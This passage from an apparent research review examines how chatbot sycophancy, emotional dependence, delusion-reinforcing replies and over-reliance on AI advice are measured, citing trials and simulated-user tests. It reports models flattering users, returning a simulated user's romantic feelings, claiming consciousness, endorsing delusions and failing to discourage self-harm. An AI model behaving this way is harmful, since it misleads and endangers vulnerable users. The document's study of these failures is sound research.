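The effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to real use. Neither a friendly tone nor the label made a detectable difference to these two outcomes. The label result is also relevant to RealityTest, because it suggests that honest disclosure does little to protect people from bad advice that flatters them.

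Every group in the experiments received advice. In the live chat, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the one-point gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The experiments support the claim that people who get flattering advice end up more sure of themselves than people who get harsh advice. This is narrower than what Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford (2026), which was that sycophancy is making users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". The experiments also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

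People trusted the flattering version more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again, yet they called both versions objective at the same rate. According to Stanford, this may be because the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and expressed their approval in neutral, academic language. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have a reason to make a model more sycophantic and little warning that it had gone too far.

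### Disputed norms

Critics can object that all these labels depend on norms that reasonable people disagree about. A doctor who tells a smoker about lung cancer is appealing to fear, but few people would call that manipulation. Reassuring someone after a bad day may be flattery or ordinary kindness. DarkBench, an earlier benchmark, treats sycophancy as a manipulative design pattern, while Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, which seems to exclude sycophancy.

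Deciding what counts as manipulation requires a value judgement, and researchers have only partial ways of dealing with this. Akbulut and colleagues published their definitions and checked the AI judge against human labels. This makes the count repeatable, but people can agree on how to apply a label and still be wrong about what it should cover. Measuring outcomes separately also helps, because researchers can observe whether someone signed a petition. Whether signing was bad for that person is another value judgement, and researchers can't ethically settle it by seriously harming participants.

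RealityTest avoids much of the dispute by testing only direct questions, because a model that won't answer one honestly fails a minimum standard of transparency. Its main results therefore leave out the indirect approaches that most people in the study took.

Cheng and colleagues used the judgements of Reddit users and advice columnists as their standard. They acknowledge that these judgements probably reflect American norms and don't define how a model ought to behave. In a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng questioned their methods and interpretation. In a reply with the same title, the team accepted that any single human standard is imperfect, because people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and may use one chatbot as all three.

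This objection applies less to comparisons than to totals. Someone who thinks many appeals to fear are legitimate can still accept that Gemini used the listed techniques more when the researchers told it to, or that GPT-4o flattered users more than GPT-5 did. But the claim that 8.8% of Gemini's responses were manipulative depends entirely on which techniques are on the list.

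## Measuring emotional dependence

Users can grow dependent on a chatbot that doesn't manipulate them. A lonely person, for example, may go back every evening to one that is merely patient and kind. To measure dependence, researchers therefore have to follow users, usually for weeks, and ask what has changed in their lives, rather than count the guilt trips and fake deadlines in the chatbot's replies.

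### Use, attachment, dependence and addiction

If a woman talks to a chatbot for an hour a day, that is *frequent use*, even if she spends the whole hour on spreadsheets. If she feels close to the chatbot and would miss it, she has formed an *attachment*, as people also do to friends and pets. The attachment is *emotional dependence* if she finds it hard to reduce and it displaces or harms other parts of her life, for instance if she stops seeing her friends.

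*Addiction* is a stronger claim. Psychologists who study behavioural addictions, such as compulsive gambling, commonly look for six components. The activity dominates the person's thoughts (*salience*), she uses it to change her mood, she needs more and more of it (*tolerance*), she feels bad without it (*withdrawal*), it conflicts with her relationships or her own wishes, and she relapses after trying to stop. People with a harmless hobby, such as gardening, can show one or two of these, so a diagnosis also requires serious harm to health, work or relationships.

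A developer's logs record the hour of use but not what that use means to the person, so researchers mostly rely on questionnaires to find out.

### The questionnaires

Loneliness scales are decades older than chatbots. On the short UCLA scale, people rate how often eight statements, such as "I feel left out", apply to them. On the Lubben scale, they report how many relatives and friends they hear from or could call on for help. The UCLA scale measures a feeling, which people can have even when they live with many others, while the Lubben scale measures a social network.

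The choice of scale can change a study's conclusion. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a study in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who used social chatbots more became lonelier later. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a later change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

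Attachment questionnaires are newer and less settled. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate statements about a chatbot from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). One statement about separation distress was "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Another about self-disclosure was "I felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with this AI."

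The researchers adapted these statements from work on human relationships, and some fit chatbots badly. One is that the person used information from the AI that week. Someone who followed a soup recipe from the AI would agree and therefore score as more attached.

Questionnaires on problematic use cover the components of addiction, with questions such as whether someone has tried to cut down and failed. Researchers often adapt them from scales for internet use or gaming. A translator who works with ChatGPT all day may say that she would struggle without it, and score much like someone whose marriage is suffering because of their chatbot use. There is no agreed score above which use counts as harmful, so a paper can report that average dependence rose slightly without establishing whether any participant was dependent.

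All these scales also depend on people's insight into themselves. Respondents may not notice that they have lost control of a habit, or may overreport signs of chatbot addiction because they have just read an article about it.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 British adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The report's summary gives the first figure as "over a third", but 33% is slightly less than a third.

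Kirk and colleagues give the same numbers for the 2,028 people who signed up for their trial, so the two groups are almost certainly the same. The researchers recruited them through the Prolific website to match the census on age, gender and race. But people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may still be atypical in other ways, such as being unusually interested in AI.

Among those who had used AI for these purposes, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. An evaluator who tested only companion apps would miss most of this use. But the survey can't show how many people are dependent, or even attached, because one conversation about a bad day at work was enough to put someone in the 33%.

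### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In a study published in March 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and other researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 participants, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

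OpenAI initially reported that brief use of voice was associated with better wellbeing and long daily use with worse outcomes. Outcomes were no worse with the engaging voice than with the neutral voice or text. A later revision of the trial's paper found no significant effect of any assigned condition on the four outcomes, so the early interpretation of the voice results deserves little weight.

Another weakness of that reading is that participants chose how long to use the chatbot. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), also associates voice with better wellbeing when comparing people who used the chatbot for similar amounts of time. But this comparison can undo the random assignment. If voice leads everyone to talk for longer, people who talk for 20 minutes may be ordinary voice users, while those who type for 20 minutes are unusually keen text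 users. The comparison would then be between different kinds of people as well as different versions of ChatGPT.

The result about time spent attracted more attention. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to report more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, according to an article republished by the MIT Media Lab. Long conversations may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have wanted longer conversations. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study helps only partly, because a man whose girlfriend left him in the second week would probably become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, whatever his initial score.

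Fang herself warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. The trial did not randomly assign how much time participants spent with the chatbot, and it had no control group without one.

The companion paper found the same pattern among heavy users in OpenAI's platform data, such as the top tenth by use. This makes the correlation more credible, but lonely people talking more would explain the platform data equally well. The paper also found that a small group of heavy users had most of the emotional conversations. If a chatbot harmed only that group, a trial of 981 mostly light users could easily miss the harm.

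### Varying a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and UK AISI, randomised how strongly the chatbot's behaviour encouraged a relationship with the user by changing the model's internal workings.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers. The researchers used AI models to write thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other formal and distant. From these pairs they trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that pushes the model towards the warm replies. They added it to the model's own numbers at one layer:

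*steered numbers = normal numbers + λ × steering vector*

At a strength, λ (lambda), of 1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and took an interest in the user. At λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The trial used these three settings, plus λ = −0.5 and λ = 0.5, all on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model.

The five settings are like the doses in a drug trial. They let researchers draw a *dose-response curve*, which shows whether an effect keeps growing with the dose, levels off or reverses. Testing only a warm and a cold chatbot would not show what happens between those two points.

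Written instructions would have been less precise, since it is hard to tell a model to be exactly half as friendly. Users can also persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered versions barely changed.

In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The table compares people who used the two warm versions with people who used the two cold ones.

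| Outcome | Difference, warm minus cold (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How likeable the AI was | +5.4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. However, attachment and enjoyment peaked at half strength, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues used another AI model to score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of about 0.28. Warmth was rising each year, so developers may have been moving towards the setting that produced the most attachment.

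### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking* something from *wanting* it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette he hardly enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split.

On the first day, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased in every group, slightly faster with warmer versions.

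The increase in sadness is weaker evidence than the difference between groups. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a job paying £12 an hour. Losing the pay might explain part of the rise over time, but not why people with the warm versions were sadder, since everyone earned the same rate. The faster rise with warmer versions only just reached statistical significance.

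The researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. The rate was highest at half strength, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, some of them probably out of politeness.

The paper classifies 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency formation, because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. But about a quarter of people would fit this pattern if their ratings drifted at random, since two ratings that can each rise or fall produce four combinations. The randomised comparison is more useful. The researchers estimated that one more person would show the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who had both a warm version and emotional conversations.

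The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. In separate tests over a slightly wider range of settings, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Participants may have become attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them.

### Effects on wellbeing, including benefits

The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, though this advantage shrank over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score based on questions about wellbeing, anxiety, depression and loneliness. The estimated effect was 0.00 *standard deviations* (a measure of how widely scores are spread), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. An improvement of 0.05 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the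 52nd. The interval therefore rules out all but a tiny average effect of warmth over four weeks, but we can learn little from it about someone who talks to a companion for four hours a night.

After a month of conversations with an AI, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group did not differ from these people, while the policy group was 0.09 standard deviations better off. Talking about feelings may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm. The comparison is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. The paper's interval for the 0.09 estimate, from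 0.08 to 0.25, looks like a misprint.

Neither trial randomised the amount of use, so neither can show what would happen to a heavy user who cut down.

Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes research on college students in China with severe loneliness. Students who used Replika, a chatbot designed to recognise users' emotional states, were less lonely after one, three and five months, and their loneliness fell more than that of students who did not use it. This comparison is essential because people who join a study at their loneliest tend to improve anyway.

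The Chinese and British results are compatible. Severely lonely people have more room to improve than a cross-section of British adults, and they may have fewer alternatives to a chatbot. A chatbot could help someone who would otherwise spend the evening in silence, but could do harm if it replaces a call to a sister.

### What users wrote during an outage

Researchers can't easily take an AI companion away from thousands of people to see how they react, but they can study what happens during an outage. The UK AI Security Institute studied a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. The community normally produced about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, posting rose to more than 30 times the average, and negative posts increased sharply. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep, and some asked one another for support.

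The timing of an outage has nothing to do with how users feel that day, so the surge is good evidence that losing the service caused the posts. A survey of unhappy users could not have established this. The surge is much weaker evidence of how many people are dependent. A thousand posts in an hour would come from at most 0.04% of the community's about 2.5 million members, and calm users had little reason to post.

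People also complain when a bank's app or a video game stops working, often just to find out whether others have the same problem. Researchers can't distinguish annoyance from withdrawal by the number of posts alone. It would help to compare the posts with those from outages at a game or a streaming service, and to follow the same people for a few days after the service returned.

### Whether it is an addiction

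Other researchers have looked for addiction in posts written on ordinary days. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that researchers found all six components of behavioural addiction across 318 posts by teenagers. Another study, described by PsyPost, analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit boards. Users reported that chatbots dominated their thoughts and that they had tried and failed to quit. The researchers sorted the cases into three types: escaping into role-play, using chatbots as a substitute for companionship, and endlessly asking questions in pursuit of knowledge.

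These studies help identify what people struggle with, and the three types suggest that one questionnaire may not suit everyone. But the researchers chose posts about excessive use, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common it is. Finding six components across 318 posts also doesn't show that any one teenager has all six. If one person describes withdrawal and another describes relapse, the collection contains both symptoms, even though neither person may meet the criteria for addiction.

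According to The Brighter Side of News' *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*, the second study acknowledges that chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) challenges the concept. UKAT, a provider of rehabilitation programmes, lists that paper as a reference on its page *What Is AI Addiction?*, which offers help with compulsive AI use.

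Sceptics have good reason to question the measurements. A researcher who adapts a gambling questionnaire by replacing "gambling" with "ChatGPT" assumes that the two problems have the same structure. High scores may also reflect existing depression or loneliness. "Attachment" may be too strong a word, too. In developmental psychology, it means a lasting bond with a particular person, whom a child seeks out when frightened and won't readily exchange for someone else. Mild sadness doesn't establish such a bond, and the trials did not test whether people would accept a different chatbot as a replacement.

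Kirk and colleagues' results support the sceptics in some respects. With drugs, a higher dose usually creates more dependence, whereas the warmest chatbot created less dependence than the moderately warm one. The researchers also found no measurable harm to the average participant. They suggest that AI companionship may be more like heavy smartphone use, which takes time from better activities.

None of this rules out addiction, particularly in a minority too small to show up in an average. Establishing it would probably require studies that follow individuals over time and find that they keep losing control of their use, suffer serious harm from it and don't have another condition that explains both. UKAT argues that distress is real whether or not the problem is new. That is a good reason to help someone who asks, but it doesn't show what the problem is.

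### Tests with simulated users

The most serious reports concern people who developed delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. Some of these cases have led to lawsuits. They are popularly called "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has established that chatbots cause it. Many cases have other possible causes. For example, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes the case of a 26-year-old woman whose psychosis centred on "digitally resurrecting" a dead sibling through a chatbot. Before it began, she had been short of sleep for 36 hours and had started taking stimulants again.

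Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in volunteers, so they test chatbots on invented users. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) created Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man played by one of the researchers. Over 116 turns with OpenAI's GPT-5 Instant, Lee went from philosophical speculation to believing that the world is a computer simulation he can edit. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of the evidence. Lee grew increasingly dependent on it.

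The researchers then gave the conversation to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side. The models answered a set of test messages with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116 turns. Human raters scored the answers on ten kinds of behaviour, and the researchers combined the scores into measures of risk and safety. According to 404 Media, the failures included returning Lee's romantic feelings and agreeing that his reflection was a malevolent being.

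GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro had high risk scores and low safety scores, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores and high safety scores. The longer history tended to make the first three worse, but it made the other two intervene more firmly. To keep Lee from feeling betrayed, those two sometimes admitted that their earlier replies had been a mistake. A single-message test would have understated the danger of some models and the safety of others.

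Since every model received the same history, Lee's behaviour can't explain the differences between them. But using the same history also makes the test somewhat less realistic. Claude Opus 4.5 might never have become Anima, so its users might not reach the situation the researchers tested. The results also come from one conversation with one imaginary man.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) makes the opposite tradeoff. It sent 15 models the same 30 messages, each representing one day, and let every model write its own replies. Each model's conversation history therefore contains its own replies, but the scripted user can't react to them. A real person might stop, argue or call a doctor after a worried reply on day 12, while the script continues. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message. *Lost in Delusion* added another useful control by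 pairing each delusional conversation with a similar one that contained no delusion. Without that comparison, a model that urged everyone to see a psychiatrist would look safe.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replaced the invented user with transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when the researchers included 350 more messages of history. Every family of models they tested, including GPT and Claude, often encouraged delusions or failed to intervene, and newer models were not consistently better. These results are less reassuring than those of Nicholls and colleagues, who found a clear division between safe and unsafe models. Real conversations are messier than Lee's, although 18 people who came to harm are not typical users either.

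Nicholls and colleagues accessed the models through the programming interface that software developers use, not through the apps. Apps may add their own instructions, memory and safety features, so the same model may behave differently in them. Researchers almost never test the apps, so *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two routes directly, using 20-turn conversations. Even a test of the app would measure only propensity, because Lee can't become lonelier, stop seeing his friends or get better.

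## Measuring reliance on advice and loss of skill

People can rely on an AI system without any emotional attachment to it. An accountant may accept a chatbot's reading of a tax rule because the chatbot is usually right and checking would take an hour. Her reliance is sensible when the chatbot is right and over-reliance when it is wrong. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* describes the opposite mistake, *under-reliance*, in doctors who dismiss valid AI alerts. To tell these apart, a researcher has to know whether the AI was right and what the person would have done without it.

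### Counting switches

In the simplest experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Researchers who know the correct answer can count switches to right advice separately from switches to wrong advice.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each check the same 100 X-rays for fractures. The radiologist gets 85 right, and the AI gets 75 right.

| First answers | X-rays | Switches to the AI's answer |
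|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 5 | 4 |
| Only the radiologist right | 15 | 10 |

At first she agreed with the AI on 80 X-rays, and after seeing its answers she agreed on 94. She corrected four mistakes but made ten new ones, so her score fell from 85 to 79. A hospital that tracked only agreement would miss this drop and might conclude that its staff had learned to trust the system. She switched to the AI's answer in 80% of the cases where it was right and she was wrong, but also in 67% of the cases where it was wrong and she was right. If she had switched only when the AI was right, she would have scored 90, so even an AI less accurate than she was could have helped her.

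The two rates are more informative than the final score, which depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Researchers may include many wrong answers so that they have enough to study. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same radiologist would have few chances to accept bad advice, and her score might well rise. She might also check the AI's answers less carefully because mistakes would be rare.

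Some people correct themselves on a second look, so a good experiment also has a group that answers twice without advice. Writing down a first answer may make people more likely to stick to it, whereas many chatbot users ask before forming a view. The Oxford medical trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not, but that design can't show which individual decisions the chatbot changed.

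### The personal advice trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people followed a chatbot's advice and how they felt afterwards, because personal questions such as whether to leave a job or a partner have no known correct answer. The team, mostly from UK AISI, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and most then discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly varied whether the model was told to stress safety, whether it recommended specific actions, and whether it knew the participant's personal details. A randomly chosen control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies instead.

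Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People who chat about subjects such as gardening also get tips, and those tips are easy to follow. The control figure suggests that much of the 75.6% reflects a general willingness to try suggestions, or to tell researchers that one has. By topic, the figures were 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below the overall figure, so the two calculations presumably used different groups of people.

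Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers point out that commercial chatbots can draw on far more information from months of conversations.

More than 60% of people reported following advice even when AI graders rated it as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people did not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. This is worrying if true, but the researchers did not vary the stakes experimentally, and most participants brought fairly minor problems.

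The trial also can't show how many people would follow harmful advice, because a second AI model checked every reply and replaced those it flagged before participants saw them. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, and that without the filter 22 participants would have seen at least one. The trial therefore measured reliance much more than over-reliance. Other evidence suggests that people can tell good advice from bad to some extent. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

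Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower wellbeing than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared (−0.02 on the study's combined score, with a 95% credible interval from −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

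In each group, about 6% to 8% of participants developed clinically significant signs of anxiety or depression, or got noticeably worse. Without the hobby group as a control, a critic could have blamed the advice for these changes. However, everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether asking a chatbot is better than asking a friend or doing nothing.

### Why skill needs a test without the AI

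If a programmer's work stays just as good after a year with a coding assistant, she may be as skilled as ever, or the assistant may be making up for a decline in her skill. To find out which, researchers have to test her without the assistant. They also need a comparison group that has worked without AI for the same period, because skills change over time anyway.

Beginners who let AI do the work may never learn a skill, and experts may lose skills they already have. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* uses *deskilling* only for the loss of abilities that people already had, through lack of independent practice.

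Results also depend on who takes the test. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied competitive programmers, who can practise with AI but can't use it in major contests. Among newer competitors who reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest, those whose practice records showed a greater increase in signs of AI use tended to do better without it. Yao argues that people who used AI to support their practice qualified, while those who used it to avoid practising were screened out. A researcher who tested only the qualifiers could therefore conclude that AI was good for everyone's skills.

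### The trial with programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning directly in a randomised experiment at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a *library* (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

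The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, which would put an average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. It was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Losing this skill would be a problem because people need it to check code written by AI.

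The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all its members finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six ways of working with the assistant. The four people who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%. These results are weak grounds for advice about how to use AI, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. The more curious programmers may have asked more questions and would probably have learned more anyway.

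In the first pilot, 35% of the comparison group used AI despite being told not to, and about 25% still did in the second pilot after explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. In a study without such checks, many people in the comparison group may have used AI, which would make any effect of AI look smaller.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial measured what people learned in about an hour, not whether they later lost a skill. Participants were also told to work as fast as they could, and someone who expected to use Trio for years might take more trouble to understand it. But the researchers expect learning to fall even further with newer tools that write code unprompted, because users no longer have to think about what to ask.

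### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

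Before the introduction, doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, but these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference.

The two groups of patients also differed. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and included more men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends among the other possible explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen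 Mary University of London, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this final rate was not significantly different from the initial one.

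Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so on AI-free days they may have been waiting for a marker that never appeared. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. However, their result doesn't rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall of about five points.

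### What the two designs can establish

Shen and Tamkin assigned the AI assistant at random, so they can attribute the lower quiz scores to it. Their study doesn't establish whether the same thing happens to a working programmer over a year. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors treating real patients and measured detection, which matters to those patients, but they can't rule out that detection would have fallen anyway.

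The Polish centres were taking part in a randomised trial, which may make their evidence look stronger than it is. The trial randomised whether each examination used AI, but all the doctors were exposed to the system, so there was no group of similar doctors who had spent the same three months without it. A trial of deskilling would randomly assign doctors or whole centres to work with or without AI for several months, then test everyone without it. Testing them again later would show whether lost skills come back.

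### Setting the gains beside the losses

Even if deskilling is real, AI can still leave patients better off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose AI raises detection by 8.1 points in examinations that use it, and deskilling lowers detection by 6.0 points in those that don't. Overall detection would then rise if doctors used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. This rough calculation may overstate AI's benefit. If doctors in those trials also became worse at examinations without AI, part of the 8.1-point difference would come from their loss of skill rather than from AI's help.

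UK AISI has measured the gains for office work in a pilot with the government's Future of Work Unit. AISI's *AI and the future of work* (February 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 500 people to have either a leading language model from early 2025 or no AI. The four tasks were based on activities common to many occupations and required no specialist knowledge. The table shows the statistically significant effects of having AI.

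| Task | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | – | – |
| Specifying technical equipment | +23% | – | – |
| Planning and prioritising work | – | – | – |
| Interpreting information for others | – | −42% | +102% |

Across all four tasks, people with AI scored 25% more points and 61% more points per minute. These figures imply that they took about 22% less time, but that saving was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the pilot. The 61% therefore depends partly on an uncertain gain in speed. A score of 10 in five minutes also gives the same points per minute as a score of 20 in ten, but a manager who needs an accurate report might prefer the higher score. AISI calls the results preliminary because the sample was small.

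The pilot reports no later test without AI, so we can't tell whether the gains came with a loss of skill. There may be little skill to lose in tasks that require no specialist knowledge. But an employer deciding whether to give AI to trainees needs to know how people perform both with AI and later without it. A follow-up could measure both with fairly little extra work by having every participant do one more task without AI.

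### When everyone relies on the same model

UK AISI is also concerned about over-reliance in energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications, where it could cause accidents or widespread failures. Operators who use the same model may all make the same mistake at the same time, so researchers can't estimate this risk by measuring how often individual operators accept wrong advice and adding up the results.

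In a hypothetical electricity grid, 100 operators work in separate control rooms, and each makes one important decision a day. Without AI, each operator is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, one operator makes a mistake each day, and operators in neighbouring control rooms compensate for it. The grid fails only if ten or more operators are wrong on the same day, and the chance of that on any given day is less than one in ten million.

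Now suppose that every control room adopts the same AI model, which is wrong on 0.5% of days, and that the operators always follow it. The average number of mistakes falls by half, to 0.5 a day. A trial that tested operators one by one would correctly show that AI had made them more accurate. But the control rooms now all make their mistakes on the same days, so the whole grid fails about once every 200 days.

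Real operators would face different situations and sometimes overrule the model, so the danger would be smaller than in this example. Still, adding up individual errors gives their average number but doesn't show whether they coincide. After the Polish study, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised a similar concern about medicine, that a biased AI could make its own mistakes "at a massive scale".

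Shared reliance also weakens safeguards that depend on a second opinion. If two engineers each miss 1% of faults independently, both will miss only one fault in 10,000. If both ask the same model and trust its answer, they will both miss every fault that the model misses. Buying from different suppliers may not help much if their products run on the same model.

To study this risk, evaluators would need to know which organisations use the same model and for which decisions. They could also give many operators identical cases and count how often the operators make the same mistake. Drills with the AI switched off would test whether staff can still run the network themselves, as they may have to at short notice if the model fails everywhere at once.

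## Monitoring use and harm after release

Researchers have to study AI systems after release to learn how many control rooms rely on the same AI model, or how many people tell a chatbot that they want to die, because no laboratory experiment can show this. What they can learn depends on who holds the records.

| Source | Who holds it | What researchers count | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | AI companies | Conversations or users showing a given sign | What people did after the chat |
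| Donated conversations | Users and their families | Kinds of message in known cases of harm | People who came to no harm or kept quiet |
| Public records of AI tools | Anyone who looks | Tools published and downloaded | Private tools, and whether anyone ran the public ones |
| Incident reports | Public databases | Events that someone reported | Unreported events, and the total amount of use |

### How Anthropic studies chats without reading them

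Chat logs are the most detailed source on how people use a model, but they often contain medical worries and business secrets, and no team of people could read millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which language models read the logs for Anthropic's staff.

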